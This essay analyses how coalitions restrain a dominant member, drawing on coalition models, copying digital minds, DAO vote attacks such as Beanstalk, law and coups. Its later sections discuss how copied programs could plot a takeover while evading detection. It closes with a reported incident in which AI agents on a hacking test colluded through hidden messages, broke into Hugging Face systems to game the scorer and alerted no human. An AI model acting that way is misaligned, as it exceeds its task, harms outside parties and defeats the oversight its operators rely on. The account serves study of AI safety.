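Members need not be generous to restrain a stronger one. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) describes a game that the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues ran with Hadza participants, who could give items to a partner or take them. When participants started with more than their partner, 40.9 per cent shared and 30 per cent took even more. When they started with less, 58.8 per cent took from the partner, often more than they needed to even things up. The result was roughly equal only when the player began with less. Selfish programs might restrain each other in the same way, provided each stood to lose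 from another's rise.

### Models of how weak individuals unite

Suppose that three animals have fighting strengths of 3, 4 and 5. In *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, an animal's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength, so the strongest beats the weakest in 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5 per cent, of fights. If the middle animal helps the weakest, their chance of beating the strongest is

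s(3 + 4) / [s(3 + 4) + 5],

where s measures how well the partners work together. If they simply add their strengths, s is 1 and they win 58 per cent of the time. If good teamwork doubles their effect, they win 74 per cent. But if they get in each other's way badly enough, with s at 0.4, they win only 36 per cent, slightly less than the weakest could manage alone. Having more total strength than the opponent is useless to allies who cannot coordinate.

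*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, by Sergey Gavrilets, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and Michael Vose (2008), models a whole group over time. Pairs of members compete for status or mates. Others who notice a conflict may help one side or stay out, depending on how they feel about the two rivals. Helping someone strengthens the bond between them, opposing someone weakens it, and all feelings fade with time. Alliances tend to appear suddenly when the group is large and its members are aggressive and persuasive, notice most conflicts, and have bonds that fade slowly. If the young inherit their elders' friendships and enmities, a single alliance of the whole group can form within several generations.

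Gavrilets and his co-authors infer that larger brains helped make humans egalitarian, because cleverer individuals keep track of more conflicts, remember them better and attract more allies. Greater ability can therefore help weaker members restrain a stronger one, but in their account everyone became cleverer. A capable minority could use the same skills to divide its opponents.

Language may have mattered as much as memory. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) simulates a population with no altruists, in which every individual wants to dominate and resents being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, gossip lets resentful individuals form alliances, until the hierarchy abruptly gives way to a coalition of the entire population.

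Such models can show that a process is possible, but not that it happened. Their results also differ on the effect of group size. In Gavrilets's model, large groups help alliances form, but in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, larger groups have more aggressive members and more internal conflict.

### What the winners do next

Members of a winning coalition may turn on each other, and a weak potential member who expects this will hesitate to join. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

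Each agent i has some amount of coercive power, γᵢ. A group X can take over a larger group Y that contains it if X holds more than a fixed share α of Y's total power:

Σ γᵢ (over the members of X) > α × Σ γⱼ (over the members of Y), with ½ ≤ α < 1.

Agents outside the ruling coalition lose all their power permanently. Those inside divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, so each agent wants to be in a ruling coalition whose other members have as little combined power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise to spare an ally later.

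When α is one half, the winners must be a *power-weighted majority*, a coalition that holds more than half of all coercive power, however few members it has. To last, they must also be a *self-enforcing coalition*, one that no smaller, stable group inside it can profitably take over. Because this definition depends on which smaller groups are stable, one applies it starting with the smallest. A single agent is always stable because no one is left to overthrow him. One can then work out which pairs are stable, then which groups of three, and so on. If several stable coalitions could win, the one with the least total power takes over, because its members get the largest shares.

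Suppose agents A, B and C have powers 3, 4 and 5, and α is one half. The total is 12, so no agent can win alone, but any pair can expel the third. If A and B expel C, B then holds more than half of the remaining 7 and expels A. A foresees this and refuses to join. Either other pair would also end with the stronger partner ruling alone, so the weaker partner always refuses and all three agents stay.

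If a fourth agent with power 10 joins, the total is 22, so he is one short of half. The original three have 12 between them and are already stable together, so they can expel him without any of them being expelled afterwards. None of them would gain by siding with him, because even in a coalition with the agents with power 4 and 5, he would hold 10 of the 19 units and could expel both. This is Boehm's reverse hierarchy without any moral code. If the newcomer had a power of 13, though, he would rule alone.

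Requiring more than a simple majority does not reliably protect the weak. With the original three agents and a threshold of 58 per cent, 3 and 4 can expel 5, because 4 can no longer overthrow 3 afterwards. If the threshold is two-thirds, 4 and 5 expel 3. A higher threshold makes it harder to take over the whole society, but it also protects smaller ruling groups from their own members.

The alliance that Pompey, Crassus and Caesar formed around 60 BC is a rough parallel. Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC, and by 49 BC Pompey and Caesar were at war. Crassus's death was not the only cause, since the death of Caesar's daughter, who was Pompey's wife, had also weakened the alliance. Modern dictators face the same kind of danger. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) includes palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition among the internal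 threats to his survival.

### When the check fails

The check fails if one agent is stronger than all his potential opponents combined. In Hume's example this is true from the start, but it can also become true quickly. Suppose the agent with power 5 doubles his power every year while the other two remain at 3 and 4. He will overtake their combined 7 in log₂(7/5) years, or just under six months, so a coalition that needs a year to organise will be too late. Human strength, weapons and followings usually grow slowly enough for neighbours to respond, but a program that can copy itself might grow much faster.

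The others must also recognise the threat. In a band of a few dozen people, everyone gossips about everyone else, and Boehm compares the result to a dossier on each member. Complete logs could give programs better records of one another, if they can understand the logs. But if an agent hides its strength until it can beat the rest, the others won't see a reason to unite in time.

Weaker members sometimes see the danger and still do nothing. Suppose three agents have power 3, 4 and 5, and everyone knows that the strongest will soon grow to 8. The agent with power 4 wants to expel him now but needs the weakest agent's help. If the weakest helps, the agent with power 4 will rule him, and if he waits, the strongest will. He therefore gains nothing by helping unless the agent with power 4 can make him a binding promise.

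### Capture among equals

These problems can arise even when members have equal abilities. Imagine a society of equally brilliant programs, free of malice, that each want only to go on existing and improving. They share a limited supply of computing power and learn from each other's different approaches. One happens to get slightly ahead and uses its lead to obtain more computing power, which extends the lead. Each step is sensible for that program, and eventually it controls most of the supply. The others suffer first. The leader may foresee that it will suffer too, once it has starved the others of computing power and has nobody left to learn from, but it can shift much of the harm onto them or delay it. Its choices are not mistakes, so greater intelligence would not change them.

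The argument assumes that a lead produces a further lead, but in many activities the front-runner's gains shrink and the others catch up. It also assumes that the programs care mostly about themselves. A leader that cared about the others would count their losses as a reason to stop, so the example shows only that lacking malice is not enough to make a leader stop.

Members could agree beforehand to limit whoever gets ahead. Since none of them knows who that will be, each has a reason to accept the limit. But a cap on computing power would leave programs free to compete for better data or for influence over the rule-makers. A leader could also persuade the rest that their own turn to lead is coming, or that someone else is to blame for their losses, and they might then never use the power they have to stop it.

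Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model produces capture among near-equals even without a leader. Suppose all agents have almost the same power and a simple majority wins. Pairs are unstable because one partner is always slightly stronger. Groups of three are stable, for the reason already given. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because three of their members can hold more than half of the power and are stable on their own. The next stable sizes are 7, 15, 31 and 63. In a society of 100 near-equals, the smallest stable group with a majority has 63 members, so those 63 take everything from the other 37. The 37 would be safe only if the others could bind themselves not to combine against them, for instance through a law that most members would always defend.

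## What changes when members can be copied

In the coalition model, agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 restrain each other because none can win alone or find a willing partner. If the agent with power 5 is a program that can pay for copies of itself, it can win alone once the copies raise its power above 7, the combined power of the other two.

How many copies a program needs to rule alone depends on where its power comes from. Copying duplicates its skills but not its money, weapons or official position. Suppose 2 of the program's 5 units of power are skill and 3 are money, and each copy costs 1 unit of money to run for a year. Each copy then adds 2 units of power and spends 1, so the program reaches 6 with one copy, 7 with two and 8 with three. At 8 it can rule alone, but it has spent all its money and must make the others pay for next year's computing. If each copy cost 2 units, copying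 would not increase its power.

The others may copy themselves too. If all three agents doubled their power, they would have 6, 8 and 10, and each would still need a partner. Copying upsets the balance when one agent can get more computing power than its rivals, so whoever sells or rations the hardware can strongly influence the result.

A market would put some limit on copying. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this would work for emulations, the simulated human brains in Karnofsky's thought experiment. Owners would add copies as long as each one earned more than its hardware cost to rent. The extra workers would push wages down and hardware rents up until the two were equal. Further copying would then be unprofitable, but a program seeking power might still copy itself at a loss, much as a rich candidate spends a fortune on a campaign.

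The copies must also stay on the same side. In the example, the program and its three copies have 2 units each. If one of them defects, the remaining three have 6 units against 9.

### Whether copies stay united

Shulman describes how an operator could keep copies from drifting apart as their experiences differ. The operator saves an emulation when it is rested and alert, then tests the saved version's loyalty in staged situations. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that saved state and deletes the copy when the task is done, so each copy runs too briefly for its values to change much. If a copy learns something useful, the operator can save a new version and start later copies from that.

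Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Most people would object to being deleted every evening, but philosophers disagree about whether a person survives if their body is destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As he notes, the question concerns a single successor, not other copies living at the same time. He still expects competition to favour emulations willing to sacrifice themselves, because when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the rest for computing power.

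A superorganism whose members can be copied would be hard to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90 per cent of its population in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would not strike, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. A criminal court would face the same problem. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that penalties might have to target the group's goals, or whoever created it, because threats to individual members would have no effect.

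Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that both species and human organisations enforce shared values on a small scale, within one brain or one firm, but much less on a large one. Copies assigned to different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An operator who keeps replacing copies with the same saved version keeps them from diverging but gives up much of the innovation. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts would deliver most of the benefits of a superorganism more cheaply, since an emulation could agree, before being copied, to the terms of the copy's life, including when it ends.

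Hanson's objections apply mainly to a superorganism that spans a whole civilisation. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would agree with each other somewhat more easily. A group that wants to escape restraint needs only more than half of the power in its own society. It may need to stay united only for as long as a vote or a coup takes, so differences that would break up an empire over a century might not matter.

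Hanson's own book-length forecast of a world of emulations describes looser groups. He expects most of the population, many billions, to be copies of about a thousand people, chosen by competition for their ability to work. All the copies of one original form a clan. The clan advises its members, drawing on the experience of millions of near-identical lives, and is legally liable for what they do. This liability gives the clan a reason to police its members, which helps outsiders restrain copies they could not easily supervise one by one. Members also have loyalties outside the clan, because firms copy whole teams at once and teammates from different clans work and socialise together.

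These are forecasts from economics and psychology about minds that nobody has built. Hanson describes many of his conclusions as weak guesses. His emulations think and feel like people, so his forecasts apply less well to programs without human attachments.

### One member, one vote

Rules based on the number of members are more vulnerable to copying than the coalition model, which is based on power. For example, in a society of 1,000 members with one vote each, one program could repeatedly double its numbers while nobody else does.

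| Doublings | Instances of the program | Other members | Program's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 999 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256 | 999 | 20.4% |
| 9 | 512 | 999 | 33.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 999 | 50.6% |
| 11 | 2,048 | 999 | 67.2% |

The program still has only about a third of the votes when it is one doubling away from a majority. A two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments delays it by just one more doubling. Human parents can also have large families for political reasons, but their children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and may then vote for someone else.

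Copies could add votes even if they ran slowly. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, and that speeds could fall to a millionth of a human's. If storage were free, a million copies at that speed would cost about as much to run as one at human speed, but with one vote each they would have a million votes. He suggests that weighting votes by speed might work better. Splitting a fixed computing budget among more copies would then gain no votes, because their combined speed would stay the same. But spending more on hardware would still bring more votes, so the richest could openly buy the result.

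In the online reading group *Superintelligence 17*, one participant pointed to three widely held beliefs: everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. A society would find it hard to uphold all three once people could use money to create new voters quickly.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what people would do if they had the same abilities. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict how many children people could have. Parents might have to post a bond that covered each child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whichever candidate could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible rule would require a creator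 to share its vote with its copies. The 1,024 instances would then have 1/1,024 of a vote each, and the program would still have one vote in 1,000.

This rule removes the reward for copying, but it becomes unfair as the copies diverge. After twenty years, a copy with its own work, friends and opinions would still have less than a thousandth of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. In a later paper, they add that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, because otherwise people would have a reason to make such copies. This would penalise the copies for what their creator did.

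Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Copying would also threaten public support for the poor, because the money for a basic income paid to every mind would run out if minds could multiply quickly. They therefore think a universal safety net would soon need limits on reproduction. They offer these and their other proposals very tentatively.

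Copying could also protect a weaker group. Digital minds might outnumber humans so heavily that ordinary democratic rules would give them control over taxes and property. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and will design their successors to do the same. Such a majority would provide the reliable defenders that the 37 losers in the coalition model lacked. Shulman and Bostrom recognise an ethical difficulty in engineering minds to consent to an arrangement. The proposal also poses a political difficulty, because the designers of these minds would choose what the majority defends.

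### Whether a copy is a new member

A society has to decide whether a copy is a separate member before it can count votes. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that human institutions combine things that software can separate. A human worker's skill, identity, bank account and obligations all stay with one person, but an operator can copy a program's skill without copying its account or its debts. Gurney and Morstatter expect copying to make skill plentiful, while computing power, time, access and the checking of work may remain scarce. If they are right, power will depend more on controlling those resources than on having a unique skill.

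A small simulation illustrates how much the legal treatment of a copy can vary. Sixteen route-planning programs, and one exact copy of each program's planning skill, served eight customers. The customers posted 64 tasks, with payment set aside in advance, and only four computing slots were available to run them. The simulation ran the same scenario under three sets of rules.

| How the rules treat a copy | Who owns the copied skill | Who must do the task | Who receives the payment | Lasting participants |
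|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a new supplier | The copy | The supplier that takes it on | That supplier | 40 |
| As licensed capacity | The original owner | A temporary worker with no account | The original owner | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| As a successor | The copy | The whole lineage jointly | Whichever member does it | 40 |

The three runs had identical routes, completion times and assignments of tasks to computing slots, and differed only in the legal facts. If each route-planning participant had a vote, there would be 32 votes under the first and third sets of rules but 16 under the second. A capable minority might therefore gain more by winning the argument over what counts as a participant than by buying hardware.

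The simulation shows little more than that the three arrangements are coherent enough to run. Every task succeeded, so the simulation never tested a lineage's joint duty. The original programs' accounts all started empty, so it made no difference that successors did not inherit them. Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. A harder trial would give the programs a reason to cheat, for instance by letting a copy leave its lineage just before a debt falls due.

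Shared ownership raises similar problems. A group of copies may earn its living from a skill they all have, and one member could ruin the rest by selling it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the right of individual instances to make such sales. They also think related instances may have collective rights and responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible for what he did years ago.

### The Beanstalk takeover

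Voting power has already changed hands faster than an organisation's rules could cope with. This happened in 2022 at Beanstalk, a lending platform with its own digital currency, which was then a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Members of a DAO vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, hold the funds and can carry out the decisions. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains why most DAOs do not give each member one vote. Blockchain users are known only by their addresses, and one person can create any number of addresses, just as a program might copy itself to gain votes. DAOs therefore issue tokens that anyone can buy and usually count each token as one vote.

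Buying a majority of the tokens would normally take a fortune, but a *flash loan* lets someone borrow the money and return it within a single transaction. The borrower needs no collateral, because the system cancels the entire transaction if he does not repay.

Beanstalk had an emergency procedure for adopting changes quickly. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), it required a 24-hour wait and about two-thirds of the votes, but new tokens carried votes immediately. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes how the attacker submitted a proposal that appeared to donate money to Ukraine but hid its real function. After the 24 hours had passed, on 17 April 2022, he borrowed about $1 billion and used it to obtain roughly 80 per cent of the voting power. He then approved his own proposal, moved Beanstalk's funds to himself and repaid the loan,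 all in one transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

The 24-hour waiting period applied to the proposal but not to the votes. Existing members could have read the proposal and objected during that time, but the attacker did not yet have the votes that would defeat them. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022) reports that the development team switched off voting and paused the whole system after the attack. This emergency use of administrator control came too late to save the money. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the team offered the thief $1.8 million to return 90 per cent of it.

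The Beanstalk attacker used a loan to gain a temporary majority of tokens, rather than copying minds to add members. The case is still close to the one in the table of doublings, because rented computing power could similarly provide a temporary majority of voters.

### Votes for verified humans, and other remedies

In a mixed society, the simplest defence is to give votes only to humans whose identity an official has checked. Making copies would then add no votes. The copies could still campaign, with one instance assigned to persuade each voter, or pay people for their votes. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that someone with a small share of the votes has little effect on the outcome and can rationally sell cheaply. The rule also denies digital minds a vote, which is hard to defend if some of them have as strong a moral claim as humans.

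A society of only programs would have no humans to verify. It could register each original program and have that program and all its copies share one vote. The registrar would then have to decide how much retraining turns a copy into a new program, and owners would retrain copies just enough to get another vote.

Limits on copying deal with the cause more directly, and they protect welfare budgets as well as elections. Authorities can count data centres more easily than copies, but to enforce a quota they would need to know what was running inside. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this means monitoring privately owned computers. They suggest an inspector program that examines everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place and then deletes its memories of the inspection. Competition between countries is a greater obstacle. Shulman argues that a country that allowed unlimited copying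 might grow so quickly that others would have to drop their own limits or fall under its influence. A permit system would also let whoever issues the permits choose the future electorate.

Voting by share, as in a company, makes the number of copies irrelevant, since a thousand copies with one token between them still have one vote, but it offers no protection against the rich. Holders of a bare majority of tokens can vote to divide the entire treasury among themselves, much as a power-weighted majority takes everything in the coalition model. In practice, less than a majority may be enough, because few holders vote. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, holders voted with an average of only 5 per cent of all tokens. Of the 28 incidents they studied, 14 involved someone gaining or using control of a large number of tokens.

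A waiting period between acquiring a vote and using it would have stopped the Beanstalk attacker, because a flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction. Many DAOs now record holdings after a delay and ignore tokens that change hands later. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes also giving more weight to tokens held for longer. A similar rule for copies might let an instance vote only after it has run at a set speed for 30 days. A program that needed 1,023 extra copies would then have to pay for 720 hours of computing per copy, instead of perhaps one hour. This would make a temporary majority expensive, but it would do nothing about copies that their owner meant to keep anyway.

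The delay also has to be long enough for the other members to respond. In November 2023, an attacker targeted a nearly abandoned DAO called Indexed Finance. Within ten hours, he bought tokens, proposed to give himself control of the remaining funds, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens. One of the founders appealed for votes, and the members narrowly defeated him. Days later, a second attacker bought more tokens than they could outvote. But the members had already filed a proposal that would have locked the funds permanently, and he had bought his tokens too late to vote on it. The team used the threat of locking the funds to persuade him to withdraw in exchange for about $10,000.

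Indexed Finance survived because some members were still paying attention. Programs could read every proposal as soon as someone filed it, which human members often don't do. At Synthetify, another DAO that had gone quiet, each vote stayed open for seven days. Over two months in 2023, an attacker submitted more than twenty meaningless proposals to see whether anyone was watching, and nobody else voted on any of them. He then hid code to withdraw the funds in another proposal, which passed unopposed.

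## Law as a shared commitment, and the difficulty of plotting against it

Every member of Synthetify had a week to vote against the fatal proposal, and nobody did. A rule restrains a capable minority only if enough of the others act on it. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted Shulman's superorganisms, nevertheless thinks law would protect people from much more capable machines better than shared values would.

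### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson describes a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thinks they missed the larger point. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where his skills were in demand, the things he liked were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check, rather than choose one by how its inhabitants answered a survey about values.

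Robots only somewhat more capable than people would resemble immigrants, and Hanson would want them to be as capable as possible, if they obeyed the law, because capable partners are worth more to trade with. Once robots were vastly more capable, humans would be more like pensioners who retire abroad. They would have little to sell and would live on what they owned, so they would need the robots to respect their property. In a very rich economy, even a small share of the wealth would keep them comfortable. Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. Humans would be safer under a shared law because a court that let someone rob them would alarm every other property owner.

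One reader objected that if engineers can make robots obey the law, they can give the robots other good values. Another pointed out that for thousands of years people with swords used small advantages to cheat in markets and courts, and that law helps only if it prevents anyone from centralising power.

Outsiders can check conduct more easily than values. With some effort, an inspector can find out whether a company gave its workers the breaks the law requires, but he could hardly find out whether its decisions about breaks were close to the best possible by some agreed set of values. A programmer may rely on the values she tried to give a machine, but everyone else would have to trust her. Still, a clever company or machine can do harm in ways nobody thought to forbid. And if one machine quickly became stronger than everybody else combined, nobody could enforce a law against it, and only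 its values would matter.

### A promise to side with whoever is attacked

Without law, a strong agent gains by robbing a weak one whenever the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the victim would have produced in future trade. A machine that could replace its human partners cheaply might soon gain by robbing them. But this calculation leaves out everyone except the robber and the victim.

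Under law, members of a society who together hold most of its power commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour faces a much stronger coalition. Law in this sense means protection against domination, and a government can break it by decree, as Idi Amin did when he ordered Uganda's Asians expelled.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, analyses when people will keep such a promise. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the ruler can take 3 units from group A, that each group loses 1 unit if it resists, and that resistance works only if both groups join in. Group A would accept losing 1 unit to save 3. Group B would lose 1 and save nothing, so it stays out. A expects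 this and gives in. The ruler can give B a further reason to stay out by sharing what was taken from A.

B decides differently if it expects to be robbed next. If p is the chance that abandoning A will later cost B 3 units of its own, B gains by helping when

3p > 1,

which means that p must be more than one third.

Weingast's main historical case is seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings could suppress the Whigs as long as the Tories supported them. When James II attacked the Tories' privileges as well, leaders of both parties turned to William of Orange, who replaced James. The settlement that followed set out what a king must not do, which mattered because two groups that disagree about what counts as a breach will not resist at the same moment, even if both are willing to.

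### Supports that do not depend on human nature

Organising a breach of the law would be dangerous for any agents. Someone who wants the majority to rob a minority must sound out many members before the rest hear of it. Each person he approaches risks punishment just for keeping quiet, so each has a reason to ignore him or report him. As his group grows, someone is more likely to notice it, and the others will take it more seriously.

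Fear of being the next victim also gives any agent that cares what happens to it a reason not to join a plot. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects people to join the next attempt, which makes that attempt easier. Members of the majority who cannot be sure of staying among the winners therefore lose by setting the precedent. Even if many are sure, the plotters still have to find a majority without those who are not.

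The coalition model gives a reason to doubt the second support, the fear of being robbed next. In the model, 63 near-equals rob the other 37 without this fear, because no smaller group among the 63 can then rob the rest. The fear deters only those who cannot tell where the robbing will stop. People usually cannot tell, but programs that predicted each other well might be able to.

Both supports also require power to be spread among many agents. Three agents that together held half of all power could arrange a takeover far more easily than millions who held the same share. The number of weak members matters much less. If many independent machines held nearly all the power, a plotter among them would face the same difficulties as a human plotter does today, and powerless humans could benefit from that. It is harder to say whether a thousand copies of one program count as a thousand agents or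 as one.

### Compassion and conformity

Human law may also rest on traits that machines need not have. Most people would refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they were certain to get away with it, so the safety of left-handed people is poor evidence for the strength of law. The behavior of people who lack empathy is also poor evidence. They cheat somewhat more than others but are mostly safe to live beside, perhaps because the people around them would punish them.

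Groups that many people would gladly rob are a better test of whether law can protect people without compassion, and the results are mixed. Governments used the legal system against Uganda's Asians and Germany's Jews. Yet criminals and unpopular foreigners often keep property that the majority would take if there were no law. Law seems to provide some protection on its own, though it is hard to say how much. If compassion provides most of it, Hanson's contrast between law and values fails, because people would have to give machines the right values for the law to hold.

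Conformity has a less certain effect. People who copy others will keep an old law going, but once enough people have changed sides, the rest follow faster. Machines might copy each other more than people do, since copying a neighbour makes more sense the better the neighbour's judgement is.

### A clear line between humans and machines

Suppose that group B in Weingast's model consists of machines and group A of humans. The machines might expect that robbing humans would never lead to robbing machines, because the line between the two groups is an obvious place to stop. If each machine puts its chance of being next at 5 per cent, it would lose 1 unit by helping the humans and expect to gain 3 × 0.05, or 0.15 units.

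An obvious boundary between humans and machines also makes plotting easier. Each machine could guess which side the others would take without asking them, so there would be no invitation for anyone to report. Humans might therefore be safer among many different kinds of machines, and people who were partly machine, with trade and friendships across these groups. By the same reasoning, giving humans and machines separate laws or courts would be a bad mistake, because it would sharpen the boundary between them. The law would still need a clear line around forbidden acts, as in Weingast's model.

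Present law draws the second kind of line, because it treats AI systems as property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that companies will by default build human-level AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, and that existing law would make that conflict worse. Salib says in an AXRP interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that how such systems treat people will depend partly on how people treat them. He proposes giving sufficiently capable systems a few of the rights and powers that private law gives people, so that they would have something to lose if the law collapsed. But ownership also brings power, because a system that can own property can buy hardware to run more copies of itself.

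### Rank and expectations in coups

Military coups show how people behave when they must decide quickly whether an existing order will last. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers care less about which side wins than about being on the winning side and avoiding a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A plotter succeeds by convincing the army that he has already won, which is why he tries to seize the radio station and broadcast that claim.

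Singh studied coup attempts around the world in the second half of the twentieth century. Attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly two-fifths for middle-ranking officers and less than a third for those at the bottom. Senior officers can call meetings and issue orders without arousing suspicion, and people expect their colleagues to obey those orders. Junior officers have to seize the means of addressing everyone at once. These rates exclude plots that collapsed before anyone acted, so they don't measure the chance that a plan will stay secret.

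A coup can fail even when its leaders hold high office. The leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they appeared nervous at a televised press conference and let Boris Yeltsin address crowds in Moscow. The coup failed within three days.

In Singh's account, position matters more than ability, unless the ability is a talent for shaping what others expect. In a software society, rank would consist of permissions, and the channel that all the programs read would play the role of the radio station. A takeover there could succeed or fail within seconds. Programs could protect themselves by accepting only messages with a valid digital signature, but they could not distinguish a plotter who already held the right key from the government.

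### How long a plot stays secret

The Gunpowder Plot of 1605 had about thirteen main members, and an anonymous letter gave it away. Suppose that each plotter has only a 1 per cent chance of informing and that the plotters decide independently. The chance that a plot with n members stays secret is then

0.99ⁿ.

Copies might not decide independently. If they all respond to the invitation in the same way, they are making a single decision, which has a 1 per cent chance of going against the plot.

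| Plotters | Secret, if each decides independently | Secret, if all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

Copying thus removes the main obstacle to a large human conspiracy, but adding a few outsiders restores much of it. If a plot of 1,000 needed 900 copies that decided alike and 100 members who decided independently, its chance of staying secret would fall to 0.99 (for the copies) × 0.37 (for the independent members), or about 36 per cent. A society that gave some essential jobs to humans or unrelated programs would force plotters to risk exposure in this way.

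Competition authorities commonly offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing ring to confess. The offer works because each member would rather save himself than protect the others. It would fail with copies of a program that cared only about a shared aim, since no copy would want leniency for itself.

Uniformity can help the authorities too. If one copy would inform on a plot, all of them would, so an operator could learn how every copy would respond by inviting one to join a staged plot. Even if copies vary somewhat and only 1 per cent would inform, 300 staged invitations would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one informer. A government can't repeat the test 300 times on the same human official, because he would remember the earlier attempts. But the test fails if a copy can tell a staged plot from a real one, and a plotter who obtained the program could use the same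 method to revise an invitation until it worked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

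Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The ratio of 700 to 1,200 understates how willing the agents were, because many were not active on the board when the attack began. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the research to be useful to many of them and were generally inclined to help their peers.

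*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as posted on LessWrong, quotes an agent that judged another agent's uploads malicious and decided not to participate. A reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. Fewer than one in ten of the 533 agents stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other projects.

An agent that stays out of a plot does not necessarily expose it, however. Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions no agent that alerted a human. If each of the 700 had independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none would was less than one in a thousand. So if none did, either the agents tended to decide alike or each was very unlikely to inform. A shared tendency is plausible because the agents were closely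 related. Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to one unreleased OpenAI model and roughly 5 per cent to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at least one agent objected, so they did not all decide alike.

The attack spread much as Singh's account of coups would predict. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board took part until one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds then abandoned other projects, and participation rose above 90 per cent. A few agents came to direct many of the others. One, with an unusually large budget, took over the research of the agent that had started the board. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some of its recipients passed work on to others.

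The group had quarrels and breakdowns of trust, like a human conspiracy. Agents began announcing their plans and waiting for vetoes before acting, but one waited only about 40 seconds. Another posted under a colleague's name by accident. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages, though one accepted a signature without checking it. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, sometimes under pressure from recruiters, but agents still acted in their own interest at times. One agent proposed such an experiment and persuaded others to try it, then cancelled its own version when its turn came because the risk to its score was too great.

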